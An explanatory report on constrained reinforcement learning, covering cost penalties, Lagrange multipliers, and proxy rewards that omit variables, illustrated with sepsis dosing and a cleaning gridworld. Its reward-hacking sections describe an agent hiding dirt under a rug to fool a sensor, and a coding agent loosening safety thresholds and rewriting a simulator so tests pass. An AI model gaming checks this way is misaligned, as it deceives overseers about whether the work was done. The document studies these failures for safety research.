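# Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning When the Reward Omits Relevant Variables

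## What are a reward, a cost and a penalty, and what makes a variable hidden?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Designers choose the reward and usually keep it simple, such as points in a game, the distance a robot covers, or a severity score for a hospital patient. A simple reward leaves things out, and if one of them matters for safety, the agent can collect a high reward while causing a state that the designers would never have accepted.

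Designers can respond by writing a more complicated reward, or they can leave the reward unchanged and add a separate number, the cost, which is high in unsafe states or for unsafe actions. They then train the agent to earn reward while keeping the cost low. We will use sepsis treatment as a running example. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's faulty response to an infection, and several research groups have trained agents on hospital records with a reward based on a single organ-failure score.

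### One patient, four hours at a time

When a patient arrives in intensive care with sepsis, clinicians mainly adjust two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) turn this into a reinforcement learning problem by dividing the first 72 hours of the stay into four-hour windows, which gives at most 18 steps.

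The *state* is a list of 48 numbers for one window, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and many laboratory values. The *action* consists of the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the window. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. After the agent acts, the patient moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, and the agent receives its reward for the step.

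A dose may help only a day later, so the agent maximises the *discounted return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Fang and colleagues set γ to 0.99. A reward 18 steps away then counts for about 83% of the same reward now, so the discount has little effect over a three-day stay. Because the return depends partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return of a policy, J_r(policy).

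A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Fang and colleagues drop that assumption because doctors also consider how a patient reached their current state.

Researchers don't let an untrained agent experiment on patients, so it has to learn everything, including what is dangerous, from recorded decisions. This is called *offline reinforcement learning*, and the clinicians who made those decisions are the *behaviour policy*. Fang and colleagues took their records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive care database, and used 14,313 patients for training and 6,275 for validation.

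### A second number, with a limit on it

Suppose the hospital worries about low blood pressure. It could define a cost of 1 for every window in which the patient's mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mmHg, and 0 otherwise. Write J_c(policy) for the expected total of that cost over a stay, and d for the largest total the hospital will accept, the *cost limit*. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is then the problem:

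maximise J_r(policy) subject to J_c(policy) ≤ d

Fang and colleagues discount the cost like the reward, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) adds it up without discounting. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets up sepsis treatment this way, with a separate cost for each safety indicator.

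J_c is an average, so a policy can meet the limit even if one patient is in danger throughout. Suppose the limit d is 2 windows of low pressure and there are ten patients. Nine never drop below 65, and the tenth stays below it for all 18 windows, which is three days. The average is 1.8 windows, so the policy meets the limit. Yan and colleagues make a similar complaint about rewards built on organ-failure scores, which push patients towards normal physiology overall but don't guarantee that each state along the way is safe. A limit on expected cost reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

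The words "cost", "penalty" and "constraint" slide into one another in the literature, so it helps to pin them down:

- A **cost** is a measurement. It exists whether or not anyone trains on it.
- A **penalty** is the cost multiplied by a coefficient λ and subtracted from the reward during training, so that the agent maximises r − λc.
- A **constraint** is a requirement on the total, here J_c ≤ d.

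A penalty subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. With λ at 0.5, two units of cost cancel one unit of reward, and an agent will incur more cost wherever the extra reward outweighs the penalty. A constraint instead limits the total cost. Many algorithms enforce that limit by adjusting λ during training, so a single program often contains both a penalty and a constraint. The papers use these terms more loosely. Fang and colleagues write "penalty function" for what this report calls a learned cost, and Yan and colleagues use "penalty" for an ordinary negative reward.

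The formalism of keeping a cost separate from the reward goes back to Altman's 1999 work on CMDPs. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in 2019 that a constraint is a useful way to define safety, and Hogewind and colleagues take up their argument. Balancing performance against safety inside one reward is hard, and a reward over-engineered to cover every safety requirement may cause side effects of its own. A standing objection is the "reward hypothesis", which holds that a single number can in principle express any goal. Hogewind and colleagues do not dispute the principle, but are concerned with what people can write down in practice. For example, a hospital can probably say how many hours of low pressure it would tolerate on average, but would struggle to say how many points of organ function an hour of low pressure is worth.

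### What the bedside numbers measure

Sepsis researchers lean on four measurements, which overlap in awkward ways.

**SOFA**, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse. It uses only level of consciousness for the brain, how well oxygen passes into the blood for the lungs, mean arterial pressure and vasopressor dose for circulation, bilirubin for the liver, creatinine and urine output for the kidneys, and platelet count for blood clotting. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that its designers meant it to describe organ dysfunction, not to predict death.

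The distinction matters when SOFA is used as a reward, because the true objective in this work is survival and SOFA is only a proxy for it. Pei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, calculated the score for 1,089 sepsis patients at the start of a trial. Given one patient who later died in intensive care and one who survived, the original SOFA ranked the pair correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single early reading is a hard test, and the score performs better across intensive care patients in general. Still, it leaves out much of what determines survival.

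**Mean arterial pressure** (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. If it falls too low, organs receive too little blood. Clinicians often set a target such as 65 and give vasopressors until the patient reaches it. SOFA measures MAP only coarsely. A patient on no vasopressors scores 0 for circulation at 70 or above and 1 below that, so 69 counts the same as 45. Once the patient is on vasopressors, the drug and its dose normally set the score regardless of the pressure, so a patient on a steady dose can fall from 72 to 52 without any change in SOFA.

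The treatment is therefore part of the score. In the 2025 revision, SOFA-2, raising the combined dose of norepinephrine and epinephrine (two common vasopressors) from 0.2 to 0.3 µg/kg/min adds a point, even if the patient's blood pressure recovers as a result.

**Blood lactate** rises when tissues run short of oxygen, so *Modified cardiovascular SOFA score in sepsis* calls it an essential biomarker, but SOFA doesn't include it. Clinicians already use lactate to diagnose septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* defines septic shock as sepsis in which the patient needs vasopressors to hold MAP at 65 or more and has lactate above 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluids.

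The revision did not add lactate either. For *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew on 3.3 million intensive care admissions. They kept the six organ systems, changed many thresholds and added newer drugs and devices. Some evidence suggests that lactate would have helped. *Current Utility of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* reports a single-centre study in which the AUC for deaths in intensive care rose from 0.718 to 0.801 with a modified circulation score. The AUC measures how well a score separates patients who die from those who survive, and 0.5 is chance. But the modified score changed how lactate, low blood pressure and vasopressors were all scored, so nobody can credit the gain to lactate alone.

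**NEWS2**, the National Early Warning Score 2, is calculated without blood tests from observations a nurse can make at the bedside: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, whether the patient is on extra oxygen, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. It shares consciousness and, roughly, oxygenation with SOFA, but most of its other variables are not in SOFA.

### The SOFA reward, worked through

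Death or survival becomes known only once per patient, whereas a researcher can recompute SOFA every four hours. This makes it attractive as a reward. Fang and colleagues take theirs from earlier sepsis work:

r = λ₁ tanh(SOFAₜ − 6) + λ₂ (SOFAₜ₊₁ − SOFAₜ)

The function tanh runs from −1 to +1 and flattens at both ends. The first term depends on how ill the patient is now. Its turning point is at 6 because mortality climbs sharply above that score. The second term depends on whether the patient got better or worse during the step.

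With positive coefficients, the formula would reward the agent for making patients sicker. Fang and colleagues give negative values, −0.25 and −0.2. Their text assigns these to λ₀ and λ₁, an apparent misprint for λ₁ and λ₂, but a rise in SOFA lowers the reward on any reading. If the values apply to λ₁ and λ₂ in that order, a patient who goes from 8 to 10 brings a reward of −0.241 − 0.4 = −0.641, and one who goes from 10 to 8 brings −0.250 + 0.4, or about +0.15. Because the first term flattens, it barely changes between a SOFA of 9 (−0.249) and 20 (−0.250), so above about 9 only the change term distinguishes very ill patients from dying ones.

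If SOFA stays at 8 for a four-hour window while lactate rises from 1.8 to 4.5 mmol/L, the change term is zero, tanh(2) is 0.964, and this step's reward is −0.25 × 0.964 = −0.241. The reward would also be −0.241 if lactate had fallen to 1.0 mmol/L over the same window.

Add a cost of 1 for any window that ends with lactate above 2, and they come apart. The reward is still −0.241 in both cases, but the cost is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. As a penalty with a coefficient of 0.5, that cost would bring the training signal for the bad window down to −0.741. (The coefficient has nothing to do with λ₁ and λ₂, which belong to the reward.)

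Looking at a single step can overstate the problem, though, because the agent maximises the whole return. If the shortage of oxygen behind the rising lactate damages an organ the next day, SOFA goes up and the reward falls then. Harm that does not raise SOFA within the 72 hours never affects the reward. The agent may also have difficulty linking late harm to the dose that caused it.

### Three ways for a variable to be hidden

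In this example, the reward omits arterial lactate, but the agent still observes it as one of the 48 state indicators. Researchers call such variables "hidden", and they use the same word for variables that are much less accessible to the agent.

Some variables, such as lactate, are missing from the reward but present in the state. This is the easiest case to repair because the state already includes every number needed to compute the cost. A designer can write a cost on lactate directly, or a program can learn one.

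A variable can be recorded in the data but missing from the state. Fang and colleagues name medical history among the features that their setup does not account for. Their state includes one summary of chronic illness, the Elixhauser index, but leaves out the rest of the recorded history. Two patients with different histories can then have the same state, and the agent has to treat them alike. Adding a cost will not fix this by itself, because the policy cannot respond to a difference that is not in its input. The designer has to add the variable to the state or let the agent infer what it can from past observations and actions. Hogewind and colleagues describe the general case, a *partially observable* decision process, in which the best policy depends on the history of observations and actions.

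Some hidden variables are never recorded. Patients differ in how much vasopressor they can tolerate, and Fang and colleagues note that for some the safe maximum may be zero. No monitor displays that limit, and the record shows at most its effects after someone has given the drug. A cost computed from the data therefore can't measure the variable directly. The remaining options are to infer it indirectly, use wide safety margins, or collect the measurement.

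| Variable | In the SOFA reward? | In the agent's state? | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | Coarsely | Yes | Yes |
| Lactate | No | Yes | Yes |
| NEWS2 | Shares a few inputs | Not as a score, but its ingredients are | Can be computed |
| Medical history | No | Only as a summary index | In part |
| Tolerance of vasopressors | No | No | No |

Fang and colleagues call MAP (mean blood pressure) and NEWS2 "hidden" when they test their learned cost. NEWS2 is hidden from the reward and MAP is partly hidden from it, but neither is really hidden from the agent, because the state indicators include MAP and the vital signs from which an agent could nearly reconstruct NEWS2.

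Even a variable that is present in the state may not have been measured in every time window. Fang and colleagues dropped variables with many missing values and filled the remaining gaps with estimates from similar records. Measuring lactate requires a blood sample, which clinicians don't routinely draw every four hours, so the agent's lactate value in some windows is likely to be an estimate based on other patients.

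## What happens when a reward omits a variable, and can a cost repair it?

An agent whose reward omits lactate has no incentive to raise it or keep it low. Harm becomes likely when letting the omitted variable get worse frees up something the agent can use to earn more reward.

### Why an omitted variable can end at its worst value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this trade in an abstract model with a designer and a machine. The state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value and scaled so that the designer's true utility U rises with it. The designer can name only some of the attributes, so the machine maximises a proxy utility that rises with those and ignores the rest. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also rises with every attribute, so raising one leaves less room to raise the others.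 U, the proxy utility and C are all continuous.

By Theorem 1, if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and reduce C, making room to raise a named attribute. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the machine would not have finished optimising.

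Suppose a hospital has ten hours of nursing time to split between two wards, so s₁ + s₂ = 10. The true value of a split is √s₁ + √s₂, which means that each extra hour on a ward helps less than the one before. The best split is (5, 5), worth 4.47. An agent whose reward is s₁ alone picks (10, 0), worth 3.16, which is 29% less than the best split.

However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that ending at the minimum "may not even be suboptimal". If the true value were 3s₁ + s₂, (10, 0) would be the best split and the omission would do no harm.

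Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy eventually takes true utility below whatever level you choose. The first is that, for every level u, the feasible states with true utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one common way of meeting this condition. The second is that some unnamed attribute can fall low enough. In the nursing example, the damage stops at 3.16 because a ward can't have fewer than zero hours. With logarithms instead of square roots, the value would fall without limit as s₂ approaches zero.

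The decline can follow a period of real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls while the proxy keeps rising, so a designer who stopped checking early would see only the improvement.

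In a hospital, the assumption most likely to fail is that neglecting one attribute always makes it possible to improve another. Treating the infection may lower both lactate and the organ-failure score, in which case the agent gains nothing by letting lactate rise. The model also assumes that more of every attribute is better. Blood pressure can be too high or too low, so a modeller would have to recode it as closeness to a target. The theorem also requires the reward to omit the attribute entirely, so it doesn't apply directly to SOFA, which includes a coarse measure of blood pressure.

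The machine must also be able to reach the best proxy score available. A sepsis agent that learns from old records and sets two doses every four hours has far less control than this requires. Limited control can even help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves, for a different model, that optimising a proxy with very little information about the true reward can still beat an uninformed policy, provided the optimisation is weak enough. Theorem 1 alone therefore doesn't show that a sepsis agent will push lactate to its worst value. That depends on whether the trade exists and whether the agent can make it.

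### Putting a floor under the omitted variable

If the nursing reward is still s₁ alone but s₂ must be at least 4, the agent chooses (6, 4), which is worth 4.45. This minimum recovers 98% of the loss, although the agent still has no information about the second ward's value.

In this example, even an imprecise floor provides much of the benefit of an exact valuation. A floor of 1 leads to (9, 1), worth 4.00, and an overly strict floor of 8 leads to (2, 8), worth 4.24. Any floor strictly between 0 and 10 is better than none.

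If a third ward shares the same ten hours, the true value becomes √s₁ + √s₂ + √s₃. Neither the reward nor the cost includes s₃, so the agent chooses (6, 4, 0). The best split gives each ward three hours and twenty minutes and is worth 5.48, while the agent's split is still worth 4.45. The same floor now recovers only 56% of the loss. Theorem 1 applies again, now to the hours left after the floor is met. A manager who looked only at the two wards that the reward and the cost cover would see the same result as before and might think the problem solved.

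Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a cleaner result for an agent that keeps every unnamed attribute exactly where it started. If the two wards start at (3, 4) with three hours unassigned, and the agent must hold s₂ at 4, its only option is to raise s₁ to 6, and the whole gain of 0.72 is a gain in true value. This works in general when the proxy equals the true utility with the unnamed attributes frozen at their starting values. They acknowledge that the agent must avoid disturbing a set of attributes that is probably large and that nobody has listed. Finding a remedy for variables that nobody has named is harder than setting a floor on s₂.

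### A robot that hides the dirt

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The nursing example involved no learning, but in the preprint *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trains an agent that exploits an omitted variable, then adds a cost to try to repair the reward.

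Osei's environment, CleaningGridWorld, is a room of 5 by 5 cells. Four cells hold dirt and one holds a disposal bin. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, use its vacuum, or cover the dirt in its cell with a rug. The vacuum picks up dirt, or drops it off if the agent is on the bin. The agent can carry only one unit at a time, and an episode lasts 40 steps.

The proxy reward imitates a cheap sensor that counts the cells that look clean, whether they are empty or covered. The count starts at 20 (25 cells minus the four dirty ones and the bin) and can reach 24. The true reward, which the agent never receives during training, is 1 for each unit of dirt it delivers to the bin. The proxy omits where the dirt ends up, so the agent can cheat by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it.

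Before training, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered dirt reached an average sensor reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while one that cleaned it reached an average sensor reading of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. The sensor reward gives an agent almost no reason to clean dirt rather than cover it, and cleaning takes more steps.

Osei's cost adds 1 each time the agent covers dirt, and another 1 if the agent is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Over a whole episode these quantities obey an exact identity:

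proxy total = true total + cost total

Here the proxy total is the rise in the sensor reading from start to finish. We can prove the identity by following each unit of dirt to the end of the episode.

| What happens to the unit | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent picks it up and still has it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
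| The agent never touches it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy entry is the sum of the true and cost entries. Each unit falls under exactly one row, so adding up the four units gives the identity. Osei's proof sketch leaves out the untouched dirt, but the result still holds because untouched dirt contributes zero to all three totals.

A guarantee follows. If some mechanism ensures that the cost total never exceeds K, then

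true total = proxy total − cost total ≥ proxy total − K

With K = 1 and a proxy total of 3, the agent must have delivered at least two units. This guarantee holds in every episode, whereas a limit on expected cost holds only on average. The guarantee doesn't ensure that any cleaning happens, however, because an agent that stands still has a proxy total of 0 and satisfies the bound.

Osei did not enforce a hard cap. The experiments subtract the cost as a penalty with a fixed coefficient λ of 2, and choosing that coefficient is a problem in its own right. The identity does make clear what the penalty changes. Subtracting λ times the cost from the proxy leaves

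true total + (1 − λ) × cost total

With λ at 0, hiding a unit of dirt pays as well as delivering it. With λ at 1, the penalised total is exactly the true total, even though the agent never sees the true reward. With λ at 2, hiding dirt is worse than leaving it on the floor. (This ignores discounting. It also ignores a small extra reward for moving towards dirt or the bin, which Osei gave to speed up learning and which, in theory, doesn't change which policy is best.)

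### How much of the result belongs to the cost?

Osei trained two agents using deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the future return of each action. One agent learned from the sensor reward alone. The other also received the penalty and some recorded examples of actual cleaning. Osei then ran each final policy without random exploration.

| | Sensor reward alone | With penalty and demonstrations |
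|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| True reward, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |
| Cost total | 2 | 1 |

Deliveries rose from 0 to 2 at the same sensor reading, which is progress. But the second agent still has a cost of 1, and since it covered nothing, it must have been holding dirt at the end. Of the four units, two were therefore in the bin, one was with the agent and one was still on the floor. Osei describes this policy as free of abandonment, which contradicts the cost.

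The remaining cost may come from episodes in which the agent runs out of time on its way to the bin, since these incur the same end-of-episode cost as episodes in which it never heads there. The agent also can't tell when the end of the episode is approaching, because its input describes the grid, its own position and whether it is carrying anything, but not the time step.

The baseline numbers also contain a discrepancy. The sensor reading rises by 3, from 20 to 23, yet Osei reports a proxy total of 2 for that agent. If the agent had ended the episode holding a unit of dirt, the proxy and cost totals would both be 3 and the identity would hold, but the published figures don't show whether this happened. A reporting error would not undermine the identity itself, which rests on the table of fates. However, the claim to have verified it exactly on both trained agents is weaker than it looks.

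The bigger problem is that the two agents differed in more than the penalty. Only the constrained agent received demonstrations, which were 20 episodes of honest cleaning that Osei generated and made half of every training batch. It also trained for 800 episodes, while the baseline trained for 500. An *ablation*, in which a researcher removes one ingredient at a time, would separate these effects, but Osei reports none.

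The nearest evidence is an account of an earlier version that stored the demonstrations together with ordinary experience. New experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards the baseline. Assuming the penalty was still in force, it was not enough by itself to keep the agent delivering dirt. A plausible explanation is that the penalty changes which policy is best, but the agent still has to discover a long chain of moves before it can benefit, and random exploration finds a rug much sooner than the bin. Two further runs would test this explanation, one with only the demonstrations and one with only the penalty.

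The rest of the evidence is also thin, because it comes from a single-author preprint with one layout for the trained agents and one final rollout for each. More importantly, Osei built the two exploits into the environment and then wrote a cost that penalizes exactly those two. Marklund and colleagues explain why that is an easy case, using the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who has seen this can patch the reward, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

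CleaningGridWorld shows that a cost can completely close the gap between the proxy and the true objective without the agent receiving the true reward. It also shows how much the designer had to know to achieve this. Osei acknowledges that the identity depends on each unit of dirt having exactly one fate, and that an environment where one action both helped and harmed the true objective would need a different argument. This limitation matters for vasopressor dosing, where a single dose can easily have both effects.

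### What the cost has to measure

The identity is a special case of a more general formulation. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) splits the true reward into the training reward plus a missing reward, and gives conditions under which the best policy for the training reward is suboptimal for the true reward. One condition is that some action would improve on the policy's own behaviour if only the missing reward counted. The simplest case is a tie, where two doses leave SOFA equally good but one of them raises lactate. The training reward is then the same for both, and the agent may choose the one that raises lactate.

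In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the same decomposition and call the missing part a correction. A penalty is a correction that can only lower the reward, so it suits a proxy that is too optimistic, one that rates some transitions too highly and none too low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think most known cases of reward hacking involve such proxies, and their method favours lowering the reward of bad behaviour over raising the reward of good behaviour.

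They tested the method on four simulated problems. In one, the proxy reward for managing a pandemic left out the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent kept heavy restrictions even when infections were low. The method collects preferences between the current agent's behavior and a reference policy's, then uses them to learn a correction to the reward. In all four problems, the agent trained on the repaired reward outperformed the reference policy. They also ran the kind of ablation that Osei's study lacks, and replacing their training objective with a standard one made the results worse and less stable in all four problems.

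The preferences came from the true reward, with some noise, so the experiments show what a correction can do when good information about the gap between the proxy and the true reward is available, but not that such information is easy to get. One of the proxies wasn't optimistic, because it deducted the expense of insulin treatment and so underrated the policies that were best for the patient. The learned correction still helped, but a designer who could only add penalties would have had to penalise the cheaper, worse treatments. When the researchers trained an agent for longer on the corrected insulin reward, its performance on the true reward eventually deteriorated.

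In general, a cost repairs a reward to the extent that it measures the gap between the proxy and the true objective. For any policy, let the gap be J_proxy − J_true, the amount by which the proxy overstates the policy's true return. If the penalty λJ_c is within some error e of the gap for every policy, then the penalised return is within e of the true return for every policy. An agent that maximises the penalised return can therefore fall short of the best possible true return by at most 2e, because the penalised return may overstate the chosen policy's true return by up to e and understate the best policy's by up to e. In CleaningGridWorld with λ at 1, e is zero (again leaving discounting aside).

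The words "for every policy" matter because a cost can be nearly right in most states and still fail badly if the agent can stay in the one state where it is wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a case with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0 and occasionally reaches an intermediate state worth −1. There it can stay as long as it likes or move on to a goal worth a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

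For example, suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state when it tries. The best policy always moves on and averages about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives +1 instead of −1. This error is small compared with the goal's reward, but it makes the agent stay in the intermediate state forever and collect a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

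A penalty on the intermediate state can repair this, but the improvement is not proportional to the penalty's size. A penalty of 0.5 changes nothing, because under the penalised reward staying still earns 0.5 per step and moving on earns about 0.2. A penalty of 0.9 restores the best policy, even though it covers less than half of the 2-point error. A penalty based on a partial measurement of the error can therefore have no effect or repair the policy fully, depending on whether it changes which policy has the highest return.

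For sepsis, the gap is between the SOFA reward and survival, and nobody can tabulate a patient's possible outcomes as Osei did for a unit of dirt. A cost on blood pressure or lactate covers harm that occurs through those variables. The cost must also be accurate for the treatments a trained agent would choose, including those that clinicians in the records rarely or never gave.

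## How does a cost become a penalty that the policy obeys?

The simplest method is to pick a coefficient λ and keep it fixed while training on r − λc, as Osei did in CleaningGridWorld. But a designer usually knows which limit they want without knowing which coefficient will produce it, and in some problems no coefficient will produce that limit.

Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the average cost per step may not exceed 0.3. An agent that plays A with probability p has an average reward of p and an average cost of p, so the best policy plays A 30% of the time.

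With a fixed penalty, the agent maximises p − λp, or (1 − λ)p. At λ = 0.99 it always plays A and incurs more than three times the permitted cost. At λ = 1.01 it always plays B and earns no reward. At exactly λ = 1 every mixture scores zero, so the training signal does not favour playing A 30% of the time.

In less extreme problems a suitable coefficient exists, but finding it takes work. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that deep learning should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In their example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding an acceptable coefficient took seven complete training runs, two to bracket it and five to narrow the range. A coefficient that works for one problem also rarely works for another, because its effect depends on the units and scale of the other terms in the objective.

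### Letting the coefficient adjust itself

Lagrangian methods start from the limit and let training find the coefficient, which is now a Lagrange multiplier. They alternate two steps:

1. Improve the policy on r − λc, with λ held fixed.
2. Measure the policy's cost and set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

The second step, *dual ascent*, raises λ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

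In the one-state example, suppose λ starts at 0 and η = 0.1. Each round of A adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07, so the agent plays A for 15 rounds, until λ reaches 1.05. It then switches to B, and each round subtracts 0.03. Two rounds later λ is 0.99 and the agent goes back to A. In the long run, three rounds of A balance seven rounds of B, so the agent plays A 30% of the time.

That is the right frequency, but no single policy during training has it. Whenever training stops, the agent either always plays A or always plays B.

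### No duality gap, and still no usable policy

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that solving the constrained problem through multipliers gives the same optimal value as solving it directly. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that maximising a penalised reward can fail to give a policy that meets the limit. The one-state example shows how both results can be right, although they seem to conflict.

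The *dual function* gives, for each λ, the highest achievable value of J_r − λ(J_c − d). It is never below the best reward that the limit allows. In the example, it equals 1 − 0.7λ when λ is below 1 and 0.3λ when λ is above 1, so its minimum is 0.3, at λ = 1. The best reward under the limit is also 0.3, so the *duality gap*, which is the difference between the two, is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). In the example, always playing B meets that condition. Their proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in those frequencies. Any weighted average of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable, so the problem becomes a linear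 program, even though it isn't convex in the policy.

Under the theorem, the minimum of the dual function equals the best permitted reward. This doesn't guarantee that every policy that maximises the penalised reward at the best λ meets the limit. At λ = 1, every mixture maximises the penalised reward, including the one that always plays A, which exceeds the limit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a more natural case. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring sites and as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. If the agent tosses a coin at every choice, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

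Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step at a site. If one site has a higher weight than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the one with the lower weight. If both weights are equal and below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two sites. If both are equal and above 1, it stays at whichever site it reaches first. The right policy is optimal only when both weights are exactly 1, but then all policies are optimal.

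Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier λ after training, while the agent is in use. The policy takes λ as an extra input, so it can choose actions for any value of λ. They prove that the resulting actions meet the limits in the long run with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far the cost in one step can be from the limit. In the one-state example B is 0.7, so the shortfall is at most 0.025.

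This guarantee doesn't suit sepsis well, because it applies to a long-run average and a stay has at most 18 steps. A hospital could carry the multiplier over from one patient to the next, but then a patient's treatment would depend on how earlier patients had fared.

Many algorithms add a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, and this bonus can also remove the exact tie. If the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of the policy (a measure of its randomness), a fixed coefficient of about 1.085 makes 30% the unique best share of A, but the designer still has to find that coefficient.

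### When the policy can't randomise

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the gap exists. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.3, the answer is x = arcsin 0.3, or about 0.305, where cos x is 0.954. With a fixed penalty coefficient c, the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. This function is concave over the range, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For c above 1 it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and none of the allowed 0.3 is used. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier for this problem, 0.314, puts the minimum at π/2.

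Here the dual value is 0.7, well below 0.954. The gap disappears if we can choose x at random. Choosing π/2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise gives an average sine of 0.3 and an average cosine of 0.7. This is the same as the one-state example, with the two endpoints in place of A and B.

The zero-gap theorem therefore depends on policies that can randomise. A hospital may reasonably require the same dose for the same patient state. In the one-state example, an agent that must always make the same choice has to play B, so its best permitted reward is 0, while the dual value is still 0.3.

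Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is small if the network can come close enough. If its action probabilities are within ε of the target policy's in every state, its visit frequencies differ from the target's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100ε at γ = 0.99.

### The multiplier reacts late

In the one-state example, the agent broke the limit for 15 rounds before λ was large enough to change its behaviour. A bigger step size would shorten the delay but cause wider swings afterwards. PID Lagrangian methods damp the swings by also reacting to how fast the cost is changing. Ramirez and colleagues used a method of this type on the cosine problem and recovered the right answer at every limit they tried, as long as the damping was strong enough.

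Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, leave the multiplier's update as it is and change the policy step. Let g be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and ‖∇g‖ the steepness with which g changes as the policy's parameters change. While the policy breaks the limit, its update uses a larger effective multiplier:

λ_eff = λ + α g / (‖∇g‖² + a tiny constant)

When the policy stays within the limit, the extra term is zero. Otherwise, the formula is based on the shortest step that would bring the policy back to the limit. If the cost changes at a constant rate, that step has length g/‖∇g‖, where g is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that distance to aim for. If g is 5 and α is 0.3, the extra term moves the parameters by 0.75 where ‖∇g‖ is 2, but only by 0.15 where it is 10. The policy has to change more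 where the cost is flatter to reduce it by the same amount, and a change that large would overshoot where the cost is steep.

The correction also removes part of the tie in the one-state example. At λ = 1, any share of A above 30% now scores worse than 30%, so every policy that still maximises the score meets the limit.

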